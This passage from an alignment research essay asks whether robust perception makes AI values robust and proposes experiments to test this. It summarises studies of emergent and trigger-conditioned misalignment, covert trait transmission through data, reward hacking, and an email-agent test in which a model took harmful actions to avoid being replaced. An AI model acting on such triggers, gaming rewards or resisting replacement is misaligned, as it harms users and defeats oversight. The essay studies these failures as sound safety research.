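| SigLIP | SmolVLM-256M | 0.329 | 88.6% | 98.6% |
| SigLIP2-NaFlex | LFM-2-VL-1B | 0.324 | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| SigLIP2-NaFlex | LFM-2-VL-8B | 0.332 | 80.7% | 96.5% |

In the Qwen and CLIP pairs, the model with the more brain-like early vision gave in far more often. Only the SmolVLM pair fits the hypothesis. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder doesn't determine the outcome by itself and that the training of the language part is critical.

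The two LFM models have identical rates at every stage, and BLIP-2, from another family, also accepted exactly 80.7% of the claims immediately. An appendix identifies the model labelled "8B" as one with 450 million parameters, so at least one label is wrong. The matching rates could be due to a copying mistake, or to the models answering from the wording of the claim and hardly using the picture.

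Some models may not have been answering the question. Judging by its identifier, the PaliGemma2 version in the study was tuned to write image captions, and BLIP-2's language component was not trained to follow instructions. When a reply didn't clearly agree or disagree, a program classified it using keywords and similar rules, which could easily count a caption as agreement or disagreement.

The most serious problem is that every claim was false. A model could get a perfect score by disagreeing with everything. SmolVLM-500M, the most resistant model, accepted only about two of its 6,400 claims at once, which could mean that it sees very well or that it nearly always answers "disagree". Perception researchers separate these possibilities by including true claims. If a model accepts a share H of the true claims and F of the false ones, its sensitivity is

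d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Suppose one model accepts 6% of true claims and 5% of false ones, and another accepts 95% and 40%. Their sensitivities are about 0.09 and 1.90. The test would rank the first model as much more resistant to sycophancy, although it barely uses the picture.

Also, untrained networks can sometimes match brain scores of this kind, so even a larger sample of models would leave some doubt about what the correlation means.

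### Whether resisting a false claim is a value

Sycophancy is a failure of values if a model represents the picture correctly and agrees with the user anyway. But a model may also accept a false claim because it failed to detect the object, or because "agree" is its default reply. Five of the 12 models accepted more than 80% of the claims immediately, so in those cases they had given no correct answer to abandon. In the published scores, early visual alignment correlates at about −0.51 with agreement at this first stage, so the relation is at least as strong before the user objects.

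Stronger persuasion didn't reliably work better, either. The models accepted 69.8% of the claims at the mildest level and 62.3% at the strongest. Weak suggestions succeeded 74.4% of the time, compared with 40.0% for extreme pressure. This would be rather odd if the test mainly measured sycophancy.

Even a model whose only goal is accuracy should sometimes defer to the user. Suppose its vision gives odds of 9 to 1 that there is a dog in the picture. The user insists that there isn't, and users are 12 times as likely to insist on this when there is no dog as when there is one. The odds fall to 9 to 12, so the model should agree with the user. If better vision had given odds of 99 to 1, they would fall only to 99 to 12, and the model should keep its answer. With better vision the model defers less often, though its goal is the same. If it defers wrongly, it makes the same kind of mistake as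 the household robot did with the vase.

How often a model accepts a claim after first disagreeing with it comes closer to measuring a value. Qwen2.5-VL-3B did this 0.7% of the time, and Qwen2-VL-2B did it 69.0% of the time. Shah and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the developers trained the models to follow instructions. If so, whether a model keeps to a correct answer depends more on that training than on the encoder, at least for these two models.

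Robust vision could still matter for safety in another way. Shah and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that altered images can defeat a vision-language model's safety training.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

For text, the counterpart of robust perception is recognizing the same meaning however it is phrased. Large language models are generally good at this. If stable understanding led to stable values, their values should be hard to disturb.

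Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that learned values can be quite easy to disturb. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as asserting that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology and offering dangerous advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

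Betley and colleagues compared the result with several controls. Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned in this way, nor did models trained to comply with harmful requests. The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the users gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as teaching a class. Those models also seemed to behave well, at least on ordinary questions. They therefore suggest that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself.

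If so, the misconduct spread because the models represented the examples accurately. Secretly sabotaging someone's program and giving them dangerous medical advice are similar because both betray a person who asked for help. A model that represents them as similar can generalise from one to the other, just as a learner that represents similarity as humans do can generalise from one bad rating to another. Good representations will therefore help a model generalise bad values as readily as good ones.

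Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment nearly absent in weaker models and strongest in the most recent ones they tested. We would expect the opposite if better understanding protected a model's values. However, other researchers, using different training data, have found it in models with as few as half a billion parameters. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with stronger models, so the rates may have changed.

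The effect doesn't depend on the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Betley and colleagues took a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had learned only to predict text and fine-tuned it on insecure code. It then gave misaligned answers at a high rate. They caution that bad code and bad values are hard to tell apart in this case, because the model answered everything in code. For example, one answer was a line of code that would display an invitation to join a cult.

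Much of the evidence suggests that the models still understood what people asked them. They continued to refuse openly harmful requests, which required recognising them as harmful. Betley and colleagues also counted only coherent answers as misaligned in their main tests. But the misaligned models did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common human misconceptions. One of them got 47.4% right, well below the original model. The score doesn't show whether a model no longer knows the answers or has started to lie. Betley and colleagues also cite an experiment with incorrect answers written by people, in which misalignment was strongly correlated with incoherence. In that case, the training may have damaged the models more generally.

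### Good conduct that depends on the format

Emergent misalignment isn't quite a failure of value robustness as defined here, because further training changed the model and not just its situation. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer case, in which models behave well in one setting and badly in another with no training in between.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were normal. They then asked general questions in two versions, one ordinary and one with a reference to fish or the sea. With 20% fish recipes in the training data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the user in the question was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When the question was about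 making a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were misaligned.

This is the best evidence that values can change while comprehension stays intact, because the same model did as well on TruthfulQA as the original. The TruthfulQA questions didn't mention fish or the sea, so they didn't test whether the model still understood questions on those subjects. But it probably did, since a question about a fishing trip is no harder to understand than one about a road trip.

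The trigger can be a format as well as a topic. Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary, helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. They then asked the same questions but told the models to write their answers inside a Python template, which resembled the coding examples. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time.

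Invariance to the template would not necessarily solve this. Format should have no effect on whether advice is harmful, but a model that ignored the template could still answer badly with and without it. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code alone misbehaved without any template. The good conversations in the mixture seem to have taught the models in which setting to behave well, and a model that couldn't tell the two settings apart might have behaved either well or badly in both.

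Training on good examples afterwards works better, though perhaps not completely. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it further on 10,000 helpful conversations. It then behaved well on nearly all ordinary questions, but with the template it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time. That rate is very low, and for most purposes the training had worked. Still, the remaining misalignment resembles the maze results, where Brown and Young's agents kept some of their attraction to an earlier goal after training on a new one.

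*Inoculation prompting* has produced stranger results. Developers train the model on examples of bad behaviour with an added instruction that makes the behaviour look acceptable, so that the model will learn it only as a response to that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues used the method on a dataset in which the answers to 90 personal questions matched Hitler's biography. The instruction told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. In nine of ten training runs, the model almost never claimed to be Hitler without an instruction. With the original instruction, it did so nearly every time. It also did so at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

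GPT-4.1 can surely understand the word "never", but the instruction shares most of its words with the one from training, and those words seem to have influenced the model more than the instruction's meaning did. So a model can be able to tell two opposite sentences apart and still act on a feature they share. The effect also varied widely between training runs. When told to be funny while roleplaying, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. As with the maze agents, models trained on identical data can behave differently in new situations.

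A model's representations have some influence on where fine-tuning makes it misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow fine-tuning task equally well but stayed better aligned, and didn't find a strong example. They didn't test whether more human-like representations would have reduced the misalignment.

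In some cases, it is hard to see how understanding the data better could help. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a GPT-4.1 model with emergent misalignment generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences, in which a person would find nothing wrong, could still make another model misaligned.

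### Reward models and rewording

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and researchers can test this value readout on its own. It usually starts as a language model that is already good at interpreting text. If that ability were enough to make its values stable, rewording the text without changing its meaning should not change which answers score higher.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten leading reward models. It took pairs of answers, one better than the other, and altered them in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged, such as paraphrasing the text, introducing typing errors, or putting quotation marks around both answers. The models often reversed their preferences, and in many cases did worse than chance. In the original maths problems, the correct solution always put its final answer in a box and the wrong one put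 it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce accuracy from more than 95% to 73%. The models had evidently learned to reward the box as well as the mathematics, so the box was a proxy for a correct answer, as the wall was for the coin.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to be more consistent. For a prompt x and an answer y with a human score s, they minimised

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²,

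where R is the model's score, ỹ is a paraphrase of the answer, and α sets how much consistency counts. The first term rewards agreement with people and the second rewards stability. A model that gave every answer the same score would make the second term zero, so stability alone is worthless here.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly, before and after the alterations. Guessing would give 50%.

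| Type of task | Standard, original | Standard, altered | Consistent, original | Consistent, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The consistent model lost less accuracy in every row. Training on paraphrases also helped with quite different alterations, and in three rows the model ended up more accurate on the altered text. On safety, its accuracy fell by 5.8 points, compared with 9.2 for the standard model, but it started lower and still ranked fewer altered pairs correctly. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because its training data contained no explicit safety examples. That can't be the full explanation, because the data had no explicit coding or arithmetic examples either, and reasoning improved.

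They also used both reward models to choose the best of 64 answers from a language model. The consistent model's choices won up to 59% of the comparisons with the standard model's. The judge was another language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases, so it may have favoured a reward model that had learned from its own style.

This supports a version of the enabling claim fairly well, since a readout that ignores irrelevant wording usually gives better guidance. But Wu and colleagues imposed the stability directly on the scores. The reward models started from language models that could already understand paraphrases, and that ability hadn't made their preferences stable.

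### Training on brain activity during moral judgement

A more direct approach is to train a language model on the brain activity of people making moral judgements. Meek and colleagues tried this in 2024, in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*. They fine-tuned several small language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on moral judgements from the ETHICS dataset, on fMRI scans of people reading about morally loaded situations, or on both. Larger models generally judged the ETHICS examples better and predicted brain activity better, but fine-tuning didn't significantly improve the prediction of brain activity. The NeuroAI roadmap attributes this null result to scarce data.

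The experiment therefore can't show whether a more brain-like model would have better values, because the training didn't make the models measurably more brain-like. Even if it had, the result would have been hard to interpret. Someone who reads about a harmful act has to understand the words, work out what the people involved intended, and judge them, and fMRI records all of this activity together. A model could match the scans better by understanding the text better, with no change in its preferences.

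## Experiments that would test the link

A better test than Meek's brain-scan study would change perception by a known amount, confirm the change, and then measure goals separately. The two designs below, one for maze agents and one for language models, are proposals that nobody seems to have run, although published methods exist for most of their components.

### Maze agents with different eyes

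The setting is the simplified maze of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, whose code is public. The objects come from Brown and Young, whose agents generalised from a red diamond mostly to other red things, and from a red cross mostly to other crosses. This allows two tasks in which an ordinary agent will probably learn the wrong goal, for opposite reasons:

| Object in training | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Choice in the test |
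|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | Diamonds | Red things | Blue diamond or red ring |
| Red cross | Red things | Crosses | Red ring or blue cross |

If researchers used only the diamond task, they could easily conclude that a visual system had improved agents' values when it had only made shapes stand out more. Such a system would send more agents to the blue diamond, but in the cross task it would send more of them to the wrong object. A module that made goals more reliable should help in both tasks.

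Each agent gets a vision module with fixed weights and learns only an actor and a critic on top of it. The fixed weights keep rewards from changing what the module represents, so researchers can measure its perception once. Five of the modules are versions of the network ResNet18, first trained to classify photographs from the Tiny ImageNet dataset. The photographs are 64 × 64 pixels, like the agent's view of the maze.

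- *Standard.* The network learns from ordinary photographs.
- *Adversarially trained.* It learns from attacked photographs.
- *V1-like.* It has a front end that imitates V1, so it is brain-like in architecture. Piper and colleagues have published code for networks of this kind. The researchers should leave out the noise stage, as Barbulescu and colleagues did, so that randomness doesn't become another difference between modules.
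- *Matched control.* It has the same front end, but with filter properties drawn uniformly instead of in the monkey's proportions. It then trains on altered photographs until it recognises corrupted pictures as well as the V1-like module does.
- *Human-similarity.* The standard network trains further on people's similarity judgements, as in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*.
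- *Perfect description.* Instead of a picture, the agent receives a true-or-false grid like the one that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, which states the colour and shape of whatever is in each square.

The matched control is needed because adversarial training can make a network's activity more like V1's, so an adversarially trained module isn't clearly "robust but not brain-like". Training on altered photographs might have the same effect, so the researchers should check how well each module predicts V1 recordings. If the control is as V1-like as the brain-like module, they should try other alterations.

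Half of the training mazes, chosen at random, appear with noise, blur or fog. In one form of training, every maze contains just the red diamond or the red cross, so nothing separates the goal from the proxy. In the other, 1% of the mazes contain one object with only the intended feature and another with only the proxy feature. Touching either ends the episode, but only the intended one earns a reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made similar mixtures by writing a generator for each kind of level and drawing from the two in a chosen proportion. The right percentage of these distinguishing mazes depends on the task. A pilot should look for one at which most agents with standard vision still pursue the proxy, because otherwise the other modules would have nothing to improve.

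Six modules, two tasks and two forms of training make 24 conditions.

### Measuring sight, skill and goal separately

An agent that ends up at the red ring may prefer red things, or it may have failed to detect the blue diamond or walked over the ring by accident. The experiment needs a separate measure for each possibility.

To measure recognition, the researchers train a linear classifier to name the object in each square from the module's output. They test it on clean and corrupted mazes that include the new objects. Piper and colleagues used a standard set of 75 corruptions for Tiny ImageNet, and the same ones would work on maze images. The classifier shows what information was available to the agent, whether or not the agent used it.

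To measure competence, the experimenters place the training object alone in a maze and count the steps the agent takes to reach it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's trained agents needed about 4 steps on average, and an agent moving at random needed 96. The experimenters should report the median as well as the mean, because an agent that gets stuck in a minority of mazes can have a mean of 200 and a median of 4.

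To measure goal choice, each agent faces the two test objects in 1,000 new mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second one about 20% of the time, so an agent with a full preference for one object would reach it first in about 80% of mazes, compared with 50% for an agent with no preference. A reasonable rule is to call an agent proxy-seeking if it reaches the proxy object first in at least 65% of mazes, halfway between those two rates. With 1,000 mazes, chance moves an agent's score by only a percentage point or two, so few indifferent agents would reach 65%. Episodes in which the agent reaches neither object need their own category. Brown and Young included "no goal" as a competitor when they scored each agent's preferences.

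The main comparison uses clean test mazes, where every module should detect both objects. Corrupted mazes could cause errors like the one that *Harnessing Input-Adaptive Inference for Efficient VLN* (2025) describes in an agent that follows directions through buildings. With spattered images, the agent could still reach its target but had trouble stopping there. Someone who looked only at where it ended up might have thought it had a different target.

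### What each version predicts

The robust modules in this table are the adversarially trained one, the V1-like one and the matched control. The last row is a rival explanation in which value robustness does not improve.

| Version | Training never separates goal and proxy | 1% of mazes separate them | V1-like module compared with its matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Fewer proxy-seekers with every robust module, in both tasks | The same | No difference |
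| Common-cause | Fewer with the V1-like module, in both tasks | The same | Fewer with the V1-like module |
| Enabling | No difference | Fewer with every robust module | No difference |
| Salience alone | Fewer in one task, more in the other | The same, but weaker | Could go either way |

The direct version is unlikely to pass the test in the first column, where the rewards fit both goals. A module can affect the choice only through its own bias towards colour or shape, and the two tasks require opposite biases.

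The enabling version has a better chance. Half of the mazes that separate goal and proxy are corrupted, and an agent that can't tell a diamond from a ring in the fog learns little from being rewarded for reaching one of them. Robust vision would let it learn from those rewards. If this explains an improvement, the gap between modules should close when the researchers repeat the training with clean images. The results for agents given perfect descriptions show roughly how much better vision could help. If many of those agents still pursue the proxy, better vision won't solve the problem.

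The experiment in the common-cause row tests only one candidate property, the proportions of filters in V1. A null result would not rule out other properties of brains, but it would be a reason to stop citing V1-like robustness as a sign of robust values.

The human-similarity module tests the separate idea that designers usually want the things that stand out to people. The researchers could check whether that holds in these tasks by showing volunteers the ambiguous training mazes and asking which test object should earn the reward. If most volunteers say "red things" in both tasks, a perfectly human-like module would get the diamond task wrong.

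### How many agents

Suppose that 80% of agents with standard vision turn out to be proxy-seeking, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 60%. (This 80% is an assumed share of agents and has nothing to do with the 80% of mazes that marks a full preference.) They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. On the normal curve, these correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of agents in each condition:

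n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.85 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2²

= 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04 ≈ 79

A version of the formula that pools the two proportions gives 82 agents per condition, so about 80 is enough. Ramanauskas and Şimşek report about 40 minutes of GPU time per agent, so one condition would take about 53 GPU-hours. All 24 conditions would take 1,920 agents and 1,280 GPU-hours. The actual compute time would be higher, since ResNet18 probably runs more slowly than their network and the modules also need training.

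Eighty agents per condition can't rule out a smaller effect. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 290 per condition. Comparing four modules with the standard one also increases the risk of a false positive. Using a stricter threshold of 1.25% for each comparison would reduce that risk, but it raises the number of agents needed to detect the larger effect from 80 to about 115 per condition.

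There is a less obvious problem if all 80 agents share one trained copy of a module, because an accident in that copy's training would affect all of them. If m agents share each copy and the correlation between their results is ρ, then n agents are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With four copies, 20 agents on each and a modest ρ of 0.05, the 80 agents count as 41. With 20 copies they count as about 70. Training more copies of the modules may therefore be a better use of computing time than training more agents.

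### Robustness or salience

Changing a vision module changes both its robustness and which features stand out. The two tasks can detect the change in salience but can't remove it. Brown and Young's model could estimate each feature's salience for each module, but fitting its 57 parameters took 298 agents with many different training histories, and repeating that six times would take a lot of compute.

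A more direct method is to measure how far a module's output moves when only an object's colour changes and how far it moves when only its shape changes. The researchers could then rescale the colour and shape directions in the standard module's output until both distances match the V1-like module's. A linear classifier can undo this rescaling, so the module would recognise exactly as much as before. If agents with the rescaled module choose like agents with the V1-like one, salience rather than robustness explains the difference. This would add one condition per task, and each would take another 53 GPU-hours.

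The goals would still be very simple. Reaching a red ring involves no other people, no conflict between values and nothing at stake, and the agent learns it in less than an hour. A positive result would show that perception can shape goals in small agents, but not that it makes a household robot respect people's belongings. The fixed modules are also artificial, because agents usually learn perception and values at the same time.

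### Language models and a cue that means nothing

The other experiment uses reworded text instead of corrupted images. Researchers take language models that differ in how stable they are when text is reworded, and train them all on the same value. During training, an irrelevant cue always accompanies the choice that fits the value. The researchers then move the cue to a different choice.

In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) ran almost this experiment with answers instead of values. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the label "(Reward: 5)" always marked the correct option. Without the label, the models got 72% to 78% of the questions right on average, so they could do the task. When the label was on a wrong option, they chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. A nonsense label, "Florp", worked just as well.

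The researchers can take the value from *Model Spec Midtraining*, in which Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on stated preferences between cheeses, then tested them on art, transport and fashion. The cheese preferences fitted a preference for affordable things, but also one for American things. In this experiment, the intended value would be affordability. The researchers would train the models on several thousand choices between a cheaper and a more expensive food, with the cheaper one always correct, then test them on choices in art, transport and fashion.

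The cue should come in two forms, for different groups of models:

| Cue | Affordable choice in training | Other choice in training |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Purchase the cheddar" | "Buy the Brie" |
| Content | The cheddar comes in a blue box | The Brie comes in a green box |

A model with stable understanding should ignore the difference between "purchase" and "buy". It should preserve the difference between a blue box and a green one, because that difference is factual, even though it has nothing to do with price. So the enabling version predicts that more stable models will resist the wording cue but not the content cue, while the direct version predicts that they will resist both. A third group should train with Jia and Wu's nonsense label. If the test fails to detect cue-following in this group, it isn't sensitive enough to use.

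### Choosing and making stable models

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measured how often 13 models changed their answers when a question was paraphrased, and its code is public. On some tests, the models switched between right and wrong answers for more than 23% of the questions. *RoParQ* (2025) gives each model a single stability score. It calculates the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across paraphrases of each question, averages these over all the questions, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm. An average of 0.25 gives a score of 2, and an average of 0.125 gives 3.

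A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a standard deviation of zero and so a perfect consistency score. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that high consistency often came with low accuracy, so the researchers should compare models of similar accuracy.

Existing models are also hard to compare because they differ in size, training data and much else, and there aren't many of them. With 13 models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is at least about 0.7. For a correlation of 0.5, it would need 29 models.

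A better experiment would start from one model and make some copies more stable by training them to answer paraphrased questions consistently. This training must not include the cues, because a copy trained on them might pass the value test only because it had learned to ignore hints. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four methods that train a model to give the same answer with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". All four made models follow wrong hints less, but correct hints lost about as much influence. The effect was usually much weaker when the hint came after the answer options instead of before them.

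Comparing existing models with trained copies also tests the common-cause version. If some shared property stabilizes both understanding and values, models whose understanding was already stable should resist the cues, but copies whose understanding became stable through paraphrase training may not.

The training method should be the same for every model. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three common methods on data with misleading patterns, and none was best in every case.

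### Checking comprehension before counting values

Before and after the value training, each model answers factual questions about the test items, such as which of two coats costs less. Each question is asked in several wordings and with the cue on either coat. The value test includes only pairs for which every model answers all versions correctly. The researchers should also report how many pairs they dropped, because keeping only the easiest items may hide differences between models.

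Reading a model's reasoning can't replace asking it direct questions, because measures of whether the reasoning matches the answer disagree too much. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on maths problems whose correct answer was always option A. Some models then worked out the right number but chose A anyway. For one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, a language model acting as judge found this mismatch in 66% of answers, while a check of the final number found it in 19%.

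In the value test, each pair appears three times: with the cue on the cheaper item, with no difference in the cue, and with the cue on the more expensive item. The order of the options is random. Mishra and colleagues show why varying the order is useful. They took a model that had learned to choose option A and had it choose between a harmful act and honest work. It chose the harmful act 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B, so it was following position rather than content.

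Let v be the share of pairs in which a model chooses the cheaper item with no cue, and m the share when the cue is on the dearer one. The influence of the cue is v − m, but this number is misleading by itself:

| Model | v | m | v − m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the value | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Learned mostly the cue | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Learned neither | 52% | 50% | 2 points |

The last model has the smallest v − m only because it has no preference to lose, so the researchers need to report v as well. They should also train a comparison group with the cue placed on either item at random, to show how the same models behave when the cue carries no information. They should read the complete answers too, since Gupta and colleagues found that the first token a model produced disagreed with its full answer on up to a fifth of prompts.

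If stability makes no difference, sceptics will ask whether any intervention could have made a difference in this experiment. Li and colleagues provide a comparison. Before the cheese training, they trained one model on documents that explained the preferences by affordability and another on documents that explained them by American origin. The cheese training was identical, but afterwards each model generalised to the value in its documents. The training texts are public in the *Model Spec Midtraining* collection. If such documents reduce cue-following in this experiment and stability under rewording doesn't, the null result is believable. A sound test should also detect failures in models built to generalise wrongly in known ways. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build such models.

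### From stated choices to actions

None of these language models would be brain-like in architecture, learning rule or activity, so the experiment would test only whether stable understanding leads to stable values. Stability under rewording is also only one part of understanding.

The more serious limitation is that the models only state what they would choose, and a model can give good answers in conversation while much of its conduct stays the same. Li and colleagues tested whether training on conversations carries over to actions by having models act as a company's email agent and discover that they might be replaced. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, took harmful actions to prevent this in 68% of cases. After training on conversations that showed good conduct and the reasoning behind it, the model still did so in 48% of cases. The rate fell to 5% when the model first read documents explaining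 the principles and was then trained on conversations without the reasoning.

The same problem could arise with affordability. To test this, the researchers could give each trained model a budget, a simulated shop and a list of things to buy for someone else, with the cue on the more expensive items. If a model recommends the cheaper coat when asked but orders the more expensive one because it comes in a blue box, it still states a preference for affordability but no longer acts on it.
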